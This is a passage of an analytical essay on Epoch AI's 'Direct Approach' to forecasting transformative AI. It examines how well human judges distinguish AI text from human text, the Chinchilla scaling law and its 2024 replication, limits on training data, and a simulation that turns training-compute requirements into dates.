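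No one appears to have published results from either experiment. The closest match, *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), predates both proposals. Its raters saw an excerpt grow in steps and guessed at each step whether a person or a machine had written it. After 16 tokens, their most common answer was "possibly human". They became more confident as they read on, but many were still unsure at 192 tokens. Programs can judge better from less text. According to *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023), a statistical detector gains little after the first 75 to 100 tokens.

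### What GPT-3's readers imply

GPT-3 is a useful test case because OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced it, describes an experiment with 12 Reuters news stories and GPT-3's versions of them, which averaged 498 words. About 80 Americans judged whether a person or a machine had written each article and were right 52 per cent of the time. A similar group was right 88 per cent of the time about articles from a deliberately bad control model.

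These scores allow a rough estimate of the factor. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives GPT-3 a reducible loss of about 0.31 nats per token, so an ideal judge would gain about 200 nats from an article of 660 tokens. If all the readers ended equally sure, their average gain was

(0.52 − 0.48) × ln(0.52/0.48) ≈ 0.003 nats

The first bracket allows for wrong verdicts, which cancel part of the evidence from right ones. The slowdown factor is about 65,000. It is very sensitive to small errors in the score, but if the readers had been right 60 per cent of the time, it would still have been about 2,500, well above the range that Epoch's staff considered likely.

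The control model's results are evidence that the factor isn't constant. By the same formula, readers gained about 1.5 nats from each of its articles, some 470 times as much as from each of GPT-3's. If the factor had been the same for both models, and their articles about equally long, the control model's text would have carried about 150 nats of evidence per token. No model is that bad, since even one that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a loss of only about 11 nats.

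This is probably because people notice some defects much more easily than others. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that people correctly expect machine text to be more repetitive and to make less sense. A better model has fewer of these obvious faults, so what remains is mostly faint statistical evidence that people miss. If so, the slowdown factor grows as the loss falls, and a factor measured on a weak model would make a strong one seem easier to recognise than it is.

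### Liu's estimate from a guessing game

Only Liu has published an estimate of the factor based on data about human judges. He took the data from *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023), which describes an online game that drew more than 1.5 million players in its first month. Each player chatted with a stranger for two minutes, in messages of up to 100 characters, and then guessed whether the stranger was a person or a bot. Players were right 68 per cent of the time overall, 73 per cent when the stranger was a person and 60 per cent when it was a bot.

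Liu's calculation has three steps:

1. He estimated that each side wrote 30 to 50 tokens per chat, and took the players' accuracy to be between 60 and 70 per cent. He converted the accuracy to log-odds of ln(6/4) to ln(7/3), or 0.41 to 0.85 nats, and divided by the number of tokens. The players had gained roughly 0.01 to 0.03 nats per token.
2. He assumed that GPT-4, one of several models behind the bots, had used 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The scaling law then gives a reducible loss of 0.14 nats per token, which is what an ideal judge would gain.
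3. Dividing 0.14 by the players' gain gave a slowdown factor between 5 and 14.

The first step overstates how much the players learned. At 60 per cent accuracy, four verdicts in ten were wrong, and the evidence behind them has to be subtracted from the evidence behind the other six. With the same allowance as for GPT-3's readers, the average gain is (0.6 − 0.4) × ln(6/4), or 0.08 nats instead of 0.41. The effect is smaller at 70 per cent accuracy, where the gain falls from 0.85 nats to 0.34. Liu's inputs then give a factor between about 12 and 86. That range contains the median of Epoch's poll, though the agreement may be a coincidence.

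The game was also very different from reading a paper. Players could ask questions, and some topics helped them. In 2,500 chats about geopolitical conflicts, they identified the bot 68 per cent of the time. Someone reading a paper cannot choose what comes next, and so will usually learn less from each token. But the players had no training and little time to think, and many pretended to be bots, which lowered their partners' scores for reasons unrelated to language models.

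The loss is the weakest input. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, and the bots also ran on Jurassic-2 and a Cohere model, about which there is even less information. The designers gave each bot a persona and instructed some to make spelling mistakes. The figure of 0.14 nats comes from a formula fitted to different models on different text, so it might be several times too high or too low for such a bot.

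### Clues that point the wrong way

Sempere also objected that people sometimes take a clue as evidence for the wrong answer. Suppose that all clues are equally strong and a reader misreads two in five. Every five clues then give a net gain of one, so this reader progresses like someone with a slowdown factor of 5. If the reader misreads half of the clues, extra text does not help. If they misread more than half, they become surer of the wrong answer as they read more, which no slowdown factor can describe.

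People misread clues. *Language Model Behavior* reports that they expect human writing to be more grammatical than machine writing and to use shorter words, and that both expectations are false. In *Human or Not?*, players who commented on their partner's spelling caught the bots only 54.7 per cent of the time, perhaps because they thought only people make typing errors. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which readers of poetry had 46.6 per cent accuracy, which is worse than chance.

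In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a version of Turing's own test with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages.

| System | Chosen as the human | Interrogator correct |
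|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

The persona was a prompt telling the model to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, knows little about the world and usually replies in fewer than five words. Interrogators mostly made small talk and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games. A judge who is only slower than an ideal one should still be right at least half the time, however large the slowdown factor. These interrogators did much worse than that against GPT-4.5 with the persona, so they must have mistaken some signs that it was a machine for signs that it was human.

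Judges' accuracy also does not depend on a model's loss alone. GPT-4.5 had the same parameters with and without the persona, yet a few lines of instructions cut the interrogators' accuracy from 64 to 27 per cent. An ideal judge would know how the prompt changed the model's writing and could use the persona as evidence, because most real participants do not write like that character. The games were too short to show whether people would have detected the model with more time, and Jones and Bergen suggest longer tests with expert judges. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model also passed a Turing test in Finnish in May 2026, but only 36 people completed that experiment.

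Readers may also start from the wrong odds. They tend to assume a human author, whereas the slowdown model has them begin at even odds. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants correctly identified 67 per cent of human posts but only 43 per cent of AI-altered ones. With texts this short, the starting assumption can matter more than anything in the text.

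### Practised readers

All of these judges were amateurs, and the definition of k-performance allows for much better ones. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to judge non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half the articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and language models wrote the rest, each from the title, subtitle and length of a real article.

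All nine judges read the same first batch of 60 articles. Four of them rarely used language models or did not use them for writing, and they flagged 57 per cent of the AI articles and 52 per cent of the human ones as AI-written. The other five, who often used the models for writing, flagged 93 per cent of the AI articles and about 3 per cent of the human ones. These five received no training and no feedback on their answers. They judged 300 articles in total, including some that the researchers had altered to avoid detection, and their majority vote was wrong about one.

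On the first batch, the practised readers gained about 2.6 nats per article and the inexperienced readers about 0.005, by the formula used for GPT-3's readers. The second figure is too close to chance to give a precise ratio. But even if the inexperienced readers' true accuracy was 59 per cent, about the highest figure consistent with the 240 judgements, the practised readers gained 40 times as much from the same articles. That gap is wider than the one between the 15th and 85th percentiles of Epoch's poll. The inexperienced readers still rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, against 4.4 for the practised readers, though readers who gained so little information should have been close to undecided.

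A reader's ability to spot AI text can also change from one model to the next. One of the five caught at least 87 per cent of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17 per cent of those by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none after the researchers had prompted o1-pro to sound more human. Russell and colleagues attribute the drop to the reader relying too much on informality as a sign of a human author.

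Knowledge of a subject seems to help less than familiarity with AI writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes an experiment in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57 per cent of AI-written academic excerpts and 64 per cent of human ones. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites another in which peer reviewers in human–computer interaction did not do significantly better than chance on research abstracts. Short training does not replace long familiarity, since *Is This Book AI-Generated?* reports that it raised accuracy on GPT-3's text only to about 55 per cent. The forecast therefore depends heavily on who counts as an expert. The factor may be in the thousands for a scientist who seldom uses language models and far smaller for a colleague who edits their output every day.

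Judges may also use tools. On the 300 articles, the commercial detector Pangram did about as well as the practised readers' majority vote, so anyone using it could have matched them. Language models are also becoming capable judges. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 14 per cent of stories shorter than 500 words and 43 per cent of those longer than 4,000. This is harder than telling people from machines because there are many more possible answers. As these tools improve, the slowdown factor of a judge who uses them should fall, which raises the amount of compute a model would need to avoid detection.

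### Text from post-trained models

The practised readers' results don't give a valid slowdown factor, because the scaling law describes models that have only learned to predict text, and GPT-4o, the model behind the first batch, had been through post-training. If the law did apply, an ideal judge would gain about 190 nats from an article of 1,000 words (about 1,330 tokens, at Liu's figure of 0.14 nats per token), some 70 times what the practised readers gained.

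After a model is trained to predict text, it goes through post-training, in much of which the developer rewards answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. This is meant to make the answers more useful, but it can also make the writing less like a person's. Russell and colleagues' practised readers looked for words such as "vibrant" and "crucial", formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic conclusions. They also noticed that journalists keep writing "says" where a model tends to write "notes" or "explains". These habits probably come in large part from post-training. If so, readers' success in spotting them is weak evidence about how closely a model of the same size trained only to predict text would match human writing.

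How a model picks its tokens matters too. For the first three batches, Russell and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so the model always output its most likely token. The loss measures the model's full set of probabilities, which text generated this way does not follow. An ideal judge would recognise a human author almost at once, because the first token that was not the model's most likely one would rule the model out. In Shlegeris and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3's most likely token matched the human one only 56 per cent of the time, so two or three tokens would usually be enough.

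A little more training can remove most of the signs that detectors look for. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and three AI models to imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Then 28 of the writers and 516 college-educated readers compared the excerpts in pairs without knowing who had written them. When the models worked from a prompt with examples, the writers strongly preferred the human excerpts. The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 authors. This time the writers chose the AI excerpt as closer to the author's style in about 74 per cent of comparisons, and as better written in 58 per cent.

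The readers were choosing what they preferred, and someone can prefer a text while suspecting that a machine wrote it. The detector results are more direct evidence of whether the text can be recognised as AI-written. Pangram flagged 97 per cent of the excerpts from prompted models and 3 per cent of those from the retrained ones. Retraining a model and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author, a negligible sum next to the cost of the original training. A small change in compute therefore made a very large difference to detection, whereas under the scaling law, halving the reducible loss takes a hundredfold increase. The text was probably still far from indistinguishable to an ideal judge, who would know the retrained model's exact probabilities, whereas Pangram had only learned what AI text usually looks like.

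Prompting alone can have part of this effect. In 2026, Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models wrote from a short, plain prompt, each detector missed at most 2 of 297 passages. When the models were shown five passages by a real author and imitated them, the detectors missed 10 to 18 per cent. The detectors did worst on scientific writing, the kind that matters most to the Direct Approach, missing 24 to 29 per cent of the imitations.

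A model's size is a poor guide to how well it passes for human, because so much depends on prompts and post-training. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people, who could not reliably tell human writing from that of six language models. Models with as few as 7 billion parameters did as well as GPT-4o. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people found social-media discussions simulated by Llama 3 70B harder to tell from real ones than those by GPT-4o, and longer discussions were not significantly easier to identify. If the slowdown factor were constant, texts from cruder models and longer texts should both be easier to identify, although such differences are hard to detect when most readers are close to guessing.

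A clean measurement would need a model with no post-training, sampled according to its own probabilities. It would also need an estimate of the model's reducible loss on the kind of text the judges read. The GPT-3 experiment came close in 2020, but its judges were ordinary members of the public who saw about 500 words at a time. No one has yet run such a test with practised readers and texts as long as a scientific paper.

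## From a length of text to an amount of training compute

A human judge recognises a model's writing after about s × ln 10 / (reducible loss) tokens, where s is the slowdown factor. To convert a length of text into an amount of training compute, we also need to know the lowest reducible loss a model can reach with a given amount of compute.

### Dividing the budget

The scaling law has a parameter penalty, A/N^α, and a data penalty, B/D^β. Training compute C is about 6ND, so a developer with a fixed budget who makes the model 1 per cent larger must cut the data by about 1 per cent. This lowers the parameter penalty by α per cent of its value and raises the data penalty by β per cent of its value. At the best split the two effects cancel:

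αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Hoffmann and colleagues solve this together with C = 6ND and get

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). With their published constants, the best N grows as C^0.45 and the best D as C^0.55. Both penalties then shrink at the same rate, as C^0.154, and adding them gives the formula that Liu uses:

reducible loss ≈ 1070 / C^0.154

Putting this into the rule for human judges gives

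k ≈ s × ln 10 × C^0.154 / 1070

The exponent is small, so k-performance grows very slowly with compute. Doubling it takes about a hundred times the compute, and a tenfold increase takes about three million times. The relationship is a straight line only on a chart with two logarithmic axes, like Barnett and Besiroglu's, although they call it linear and Convergence Analysis repeats the word.

The formula also assumes that the developer wants the lowest loss for the training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that developers often train a small model on far more data than the formula assumes, because a small model is cheaper to run. Such a model has a higher loss than the formula gives for its compute, so a judge should recognise it sooner.

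### The required horizon

The required horizon is the k-performance that a forecaster assumes is enough for a model to do a given task. For scientific research, Epoch AI starts from the length of a paper. An analysis of 120 million papers found that the average one in 2014 had 8.4 pages. At 500 words a page and 0.75 words per token, that makes 5,600 tokens. (Epoch AI's footnote has "tokens/word", which is upside down, but the total is right.)

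In the interactive model, the horizon comes from guesses by Epoch AI's staff, who used the 5,600-token paper as a reference point. The resulting distribution has a median of about 21,000 tokens, or nearly four papers, and an 80 per cent range of 2,000 to 222,000. Epoch AI says its guesses allow for the scaling law coming from internet text, which may be part of the reason they are so high.

There are other reasons to choose a longer horizon. When Barnett announced the method, a commenter pointed out that the equations of physics are short but finding them requires holding many things in mind, so the length of the finished product may understate the length of the thinking. Convergence Analysis suggest that a model might have to convince a judge over a larger body of work than one paper. Barnett and Besiroglu think that uncertainty about the horizon may be greater than uncertainty about the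 scaling law. They propose calibrating the choice on games such as noughts and crosses, chess and Go. For each game, they would use the method to estimate how much compute a program needs to match people, then compare the estimate with what developers actually used.

### A worked example

Take a horizon of one paper, 5,600 tokens, and a slowdown factor of 53, the median of Epoch's poll. The required reducible loss is

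53 × 2.303 / 5,600 ≈ 0.022 nats per token

which is less than a tenth of Chinchilla's 0.25. Solving 1070 / C^0.154 = 0.022 for C gives about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, or five million times Chinchilla's training compute.

If the slowdown factor is 10 instead, near the low end of the poll, the model has to be much better to last as long, and the requirement rises to about 10^35 FLOP. If the factor is 290, near the high end, the requirement drops to about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A tenfold change in either the slowdown factor or the horizon changes the requirement by about 6.5 orders of magnitude. With the factor fixed at 53, the 80 per cent range for the horizon gives requirements from 4 × 10^27 to 7 × 10^40 FLOP. If we treat the two guesses as independent, their combined 80 per cent range is about 10^25 to 10^43 FLOP, which doesn't include uncertainty about the scaling law itself.

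Barnett's numbers in 2023 were narrower. His central estimate was 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP, using 2022 algorithms, with 10^40 as a reasonable hard upper bound. He based these on the length of text over which Chinchilla could reason coherently. Someone who thinks it can manage a tweet but not a short blog post should put the slowdown factor between 10 and 50, and can then find the compute at which the curves for those factors reach the length of a paper. The formula gives about 10^35 FLOP for a factor of 10 and 4 × 10^30 for a factor of 50, close to his central range. At 10^40 FLOP, even a judge less than twice as slow as the ideal one would need a whole paper.

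This is a sensible way to get a rough number, but it replaces the judge's task with a different one. Incoherence in a blog post doesn't always reveal that a machine wrote it, and style can make a machine easy to recognise even when the post is coherent. The difference matters because, with a slowdown factor of 2,500, a low estimate for GPT-3's amateur readers, the formula gives a requirement of only 4 × 10^19 FLOP for a paper, thousands of times less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3. No one thinks GPT-3 could do research, so a factor measured on such readers can't give a useful bound.

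### The replication of the scaling law

All of these figures depend on constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, and the fit turned out to be faulty. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), including Erdil and Barnett, tried to reproduce it in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 training runs from a chart in the 2022 paper. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its dot, and its loss, to within about 0.01 nats, from the dot's colour. They left out five runs that had unusually high losses and had used very little data for the size of the model, and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

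| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Replication | Standard error of the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293.23 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

One cause of the difference was rounding. The published paper gives β as 0.28, while comments in its source file give 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, this rounding inflates the data penalty by about 13 per cent. The other cause was the optimiser, the program that searches for the best-fitting constants. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the optimiser stop too early. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this. The early stopping also explains why they reported that the best N grows as C to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that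 such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs.

The new constants agree better with the rest of the original paper. Hoffmann and colleagues had also estimated the best split in two other ways, and they used those estimates to give Chinchilla 20 tokens of data per parameter. Their fitted formula implied about 70, while the replication's constants imply about 20. This agreement is good evidence for the new constants, because the other two methods do not rely on the faulty fit.

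With the new constants the formula becomes

reducible loss ≈ 2,709 / C^0.178

The constant in the numerator is larger, but the loss falls faster as compute grows, and at this scale the faster fall has a much larger effect. A tenfold change in the horizon or the slowdown factor now changes the required training compute by 5.6 orders of magnitude instead of 6.5.

| Slowdown factor | Reducible loss needed for 5,600 tokens | Compute, original constants | Compute, replication |
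|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0041 | 10^35 FLOP | 4 × 10^32 FLOP |
| 53 | 0.022 | 3 × 10^30 FLOP | 4 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 290 | 0.12 | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |

The central example falls by a factor of about a hundred. When Convergence Analysis put the new constants into the notebook Epoch published with the method, the median requirement fell by the same factor, from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP. Their medians are higher than the worked example largely because the elicited horizon is longer than a paper. They suspect that the notebook and the interactive model use different guesses, so they warn against reading their figures as an update of Epoch's forecast.

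Even the replication's estimate depends more on five small training runs, out of 245, than a forecast about the economy should. When Besiroglu and colleagues put back those five runs, which they had omitted, B rose to 12,530 with a standard error of 61,650, and β rose to 0.452. Those constants lower the central example by another factor of ten, to about 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

Epoch AI's description of the interactive model also gives A as 306 instead of the original 406. This is probably a misprint, since Convergence Analysis lists 406 for the notebook. If the model did use 306, its compute requirements would be 2.3 times too low, which is a tiny error compared with the other uncertainties. The spread that the interactive model gives the constants matters far more. It sets β to 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Varying β by one standard deviation in either direction, with everything else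 fixed, gives a range of about 10^28 to 10^34 FLOP in the worked example. The model sets B to 411 with a standard deviation of 25, which practically rules out the replication's value of 2,085.

### What the formula predicts for existing models

The formula also gives a k-performance for existing models. These are the predictions for a judge with a slowdown factor of 53.

| Model | Training compute | Tokens, original constants | Tokens, replication |
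|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 390 | 640 |
| Chinchilla | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | 490 | 780 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 900 | 1,500 |
| A hypothetical larger model | 10^27 FLOP | 1,600 | 2,900 |

Liu uses an outside estimate of GPT-4's training compute, and the last two rows assume that the developer divided the compute budget optimally. By this estimate, GPT-4 without post-training could write a sixth to a quarter of a paper before its text could be distinguished from human writing. A model with 50 times as much compute could write roughly 30 to 50 per cent of one.

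Under the replication's constants and a slowdown factor of 290, which corresponds to the least discerning judges in the poll, GPT-4 would have a k-performance of about 8,000 tokens, well over the length of a paper. Yet GPT-4 did not automate science. If the constants are right, either the slowdown factor must be lower for the judges who matter, or a single paper is too short a horizon, or producing a convincing paper is not enough to automate science.

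Liu used the original constants and a slowdown factor of 10 to argue that the first artificial general intelligence will not be a scaled-up GPT. He calculated that GPT-4 could write about 170 tokens before a reader could distinguish its text from a human's, and that a model that could write a 4,000-word paper undetected would need two billion times the compute. If GPT-4 cost 10 million dollars to train, that model would cost about 200 years of world economic output. With the replication's constants, the figure falls to about one year. That is still far more than anyone could spend on a training run, but Liu called his conclusion "virtually certain" because the gap in compute was so large, and most of that gap came from a faulty fit.

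### The dispute over E

The required reducible loss of 0.022 nats is a small difference between two much larger numbers, the model's loss and the entropy of human text. Nobody knows the entropy to within 0.022 nats. The replication raised the entropy estimate, E, by 0.12 nats, more than five times the required loss, and the standard error of the new estimate is larger than 0.022.

Barnett conceded the objection that E may be only the lowest loss that one family of models can reach, and so may lie above the entropy. He replied that a broad enough class of models would reach the entropy, and he also defended the fit as the best source available when he wrote.

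These replies support the general idea better than they support the numbers. Suppose that the models' floor lies 0.05 nats above the entropy, or about 3 per cent of E. An ideal judge then gains at least 0.05 nats per token, however large the model, and a human judge with a slowdown factor of 53 never needs more than about 2,400 tokens. No amount of compute would make such a model's text indistinguishable from human text over the length of a paper. The calculated requirement would not be an upper bound, and developers would have to change the architecture to make further progress.

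Other estimates of the entropy are far too rough to settle this, because they differ from one another by tenths of a bit per character, while the required reducible loss is about 0.007. Liu collected estimates and found that most cluster around 0.8 bits per character, with E the outlier at 0.54. The replication's E comes to about 0.58 by the same conversion. Most of the other estimates are only upper limits, so they do not contradict the lower figures, and Liu suspects that much of the difference comes from how well the tokens suit the text.

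*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the same formula to models that do not write one token after another. The exponents were similar, but for a given budget these models did best with 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than the original formula gives. This suggests that the exponents carry over between architectures better than the other constants do.

### Internet text and scientific papers

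Chinchilla's training text was 55 per cent web pages, 30 per cent books and 10 per cent news, with computer code and Wikipedia making up the rest. Scientific papers had no category of their own. The Direct Approach therefore takes a scaling law fitted to mostly ordinary prose and applies it to scientific papers, which are harder in some ways and more formulaic in others.

Hoffmann and colleagues checked whether the best split depended on the text. The best model size grew as C^0.50 on C4 and as C^0.53 on computer code, both close to their main results. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) argues that the exact proportions vary more than this implies. For the same budget, Hoffmann and colleagues' methods recommend a model of 40 billion parameters on their web text and one of 73 billion on C4. But the 40 billion figure comes from the faulty fit, and the replication's constants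 give about 72 billion for that budget, so the difference probably had little to do with the text.

This is reassuring about how to divide a budget, but the forecast depends on how fast the loss on scientific papers approaches its floor, which is hard to infer from the split. Convergence Analysis reports that Epoch sees no reason why the relationship should not extend to scientific text. Barnett was more cautious, writing that the law might be a poor guide to how hard it is to learn scientific reasoning, and that he wanted to use data on scientific tasks but had none. Scientific text probably follows a law of the same form, since many kinds of data do, but it would be a coincidence if the constants were the same, and a modest difference in β changes the estimate by several orders of magnitude.

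### How much text there is

The formula gives an amount of data as well as compute. With the original constants, the worked example needs a model of about 35 trillion parameters and 14,000 trillion tokens of text. That much text is nearly a thousand times the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3, and about 6,000 times the entire collection that Hoffmann and colleagues drew on, which held about 2.4 trillion tokens. They warned in 2022 that larger models would need far more data than developers were then using.

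The replication's constants require far less data than the original ones, about 300 trillion tokens, which is 20 times what Llama 3 was trained on. A developer with only 100 trillion could compensate by training a larger model, which would take about twice the compute. But adding parameters does not reduce the data penalty, so with fewer than about 41 trillion tokens, no model of any size could reach the required loss. With the original constants, this minimum is 1,900 trillion.

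Scientific papers alone would not provide nearly enough text. If the 120 million papers in the analysis that Epoch AI cites averaged 5,600 tokens, they would hold about 670 billion tokens, less than half of what Chinchilla trained on. For a model trained on each paper once, the data penalty would be at least 0.1 nats with the new constants and 0.2 with the old ones, several times the permitted loss. The model would have to learn most of what it needs from other kinds of text, or train on the same papers many times. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula does not cover repeated training on the same text, because nearly all of their training text was new to the model.

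Another commenter on Barnett's announcement argued that developers have probably already used all the scientific papers they can get, so any text they add will mostly be about something else. The average loss could then keep falling because the model gets better at everything except science. A forecaster who watched only the average would mistake this for progress towards a model that can write papers.

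### Extrapolating the curve

To fit the law, Hoffmann and colleagues compared models at fixed budgets of up to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Chinchilla, trained with about 200 times as much compute, then performed roughly as they had predicted. The worked example requires a billion times the largest of those budgets with the original constants, and about ten million times with the new ones. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute than a simple power law implies, and they had only two comparable large models, Chinchilla and Gopher, to test their predictions.

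Scaling laws also call for some caution because an earlier one fitted its own data well and still gave bad advice. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Developers followed this advice for two years and built models that were far too large for their data. Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the error to the training schedule, which had made runs on small amounts of data look worse than they should have.

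Later work has mostly upheld the revised advice. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and found that this barely affected the recommended split. But many combinations of constants can predict the same split in the range where researchers have data but different losses far outside it. Besiroglu and colleagues' uncertainty about the split grows with distance from the data, and for budgets of 10^26 FLOP or more, their fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) names this kind of difficulty after the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. One work it cites claims in its title that scaling laws extrapolate 300 times past the fit. The Direct Approach needs them to extrapolate at least tens of thousands of times further than that.

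A formula can fit a set of training runs closely and still be much less accurate outside their range. *Skaling* (2026) compares Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with one that also lets the effects of model size and data interact. On one large set of training runs, the older formula explained 99.5 per cent of the variation in loss, yet its error on the most distant runs was three times its error within the fitted range. The new formula was more accurate within the range and about equally inaccurate far outside it. When the researchers fitted both to an L-shaped subset of the runs, the older formula's error on the distant runs was six times the new one's. No formula was best in every comparison, and a modified version of the older one did best on the distant runs in the full set. All these tests extrapolate much less far than a forecast from Chinchilla to a model that could write a convincing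 paper.

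## From training compute to a date

To turn a compute requirement into a date, we need to estimate when a developer could afford that much compute. Epoch AI's interactive model does this by repeating one calculation many times with different random inputs. The forecast probability for a year is the share of runs in which developers can meet the requirement by that year.

### One run of the simulation

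Each run has five steps:

1. Draw a compute requirement from the distribution that follows from the scaling law, the required horizon and the slowdown factor.
2. Project how much developers will spend on the largest training run of each year.
3. Project how many operations a dollar will buy, and multiply by the spending to get physical compute.
4. Project the gain from better algorithms, and multiply physical compute by it to get effective compute.
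5. Record the first year in which effective compute exceeds the requirement.

The table lists the main inputs apart from the requirement. The ranges for spending growth and algorithmic progress come from Epoch AI's main text, because the appendix still has older ones.

| Input | Central value | 80 per cent range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run in 2023 | $61 million | fixed | Guess at GPT-4's cost, updated |
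| Growth in spending per year | 196% | 146% to 246% | Trend for all significant training runs |
| Growth in world output per year | 1.9% | 0.4% to 4.75% | OECD projection |
| Ceiling on spending, as a share of world output | 0.14% | 0.0137% to 1.46% | Tentative guess |
| Operations per dollar in 2023 | 4 × 10^17 | fixed | $5,000 chip used for about three years |
| Yearly gain from specialised hardware | 26% | 10% to 78% | Staff poll |
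| Algorithmic progress in computer vision, in orders of magnitude per year | 0.4 | 0.244 to 0.775 | Earlier Epoch study |
| Multiplier for applying that rate to transformative AI | 0.66 | 0.36 to 1.24 | Staff poll |
| Ceiling on the total gain from algorithms | 10^5.2 | 10^2.2 to 10^12 | Staff poll |

At the central rate, spending on the largest run nearly triples every year, and within 14 years a single run would cost more than the world produces. The simulation therefore has a ceiling, which it applies with the formula

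actual spending = l × (1 − e^(−v/l))

where v is the spending that the growth rate alone would give and l is the ceiling. When v is far below l, the formula hardly changes it. When v equals l, actual spending is 63 per cent of the ceiling, and it then levels off. In 2023 the central ceiling was about $165 billion, and the 80 per cent range ran from $16 billion to $1.7 trillion. Gains from algorithms level off in the same way.

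Chips designed for AI can improve faster than ordinary ones, but the simulation caps the extra gain at 250-fold. Epoch AI bases the cap on the TPU, Google's AI chip. The first version was 15 to 30 times faster than the general-purpose chips of its day, and later versions added roughly another tenfold. (The printed formula takes the larger of the projected gain and 250, which would grant the whole gain at once. A cap needs the smaller.)

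A single run with every input at its central value shows how the parts combine. It assumes ordinary chip performance grows by 30 per cent a year, a rate Epoch AI uses as an example, and adds the gain from specialisation.

| Year | Spending | Operations per dollar | Physical compute, FLOP | Gain from algorithms | Effective compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $61 million | 4 × 10^17 | 2 × 10^25 | 1 | 2 × 10^25 |
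| 2026 | $1.6 billion | 2 × 10^18 | 3 × 10^27 | 6 | 2 × 10^28 |
| 2029 | $37 billion | 8 × 10^18 | 3 × 10^29 | 39 | 10^31 |
| 2030 | $89 billion | 10^19 | 10^30 | 72 | 8 × 10^31 |
| 2034 | $200 billion | 9 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^31 | 830 | 2 × 10^34 |

With the original scaling law, the median guesses for the horizon (21,000 tokens) and the slowdown factor (53) give a requirement of about 10^34 FLOP, which this run reaches in 2034.

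Effective compute grows about ninefold a year at first, and spending accounts for about half of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Once spending reaches its ceiling, around 2031, growth falls to about threefold a year. It slows again when algorithms approach their limit in the 2040s. A run that doesn't meet its compute requirement before growth slows can therefore take decades longer to reach it, which is why the forecast has a long tail.

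### How fast algorithms improve

Epoch's figure of 0.4 orders of magnitude per year means that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, has halved about every nine months. An older record of progress on the same test showed efficiency rising 44-fold over seven years, or doubling about every 16 months. That is 0.23 orders of magnitude per year, little more than half of Epoch's rate.

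Both rates come from image recognition. In his article for Epoch AI, Barnett points out that researchers can improve a score on one test with tricks that help nowhere else, so such measurements probably overstate general progress. The multiplier of 0.66 allows for this by cutting the central rate to 0.27 orders of magnitude per year, or about 1.8 times per year, but the multiplier comes from a poll.

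The simulation also treats algorithms and hardware as independent, which Barnett gives a reason to doubt. In chess programs and several kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, better algorithms have contributed about as much as better hardware. He thinks this could be because new algorithms only work on fast machines, or because finding them takes many experiments. In either case, algorithmic progress should slow when spending on compute does, and the simulation would overstate effective compute in the later decades.

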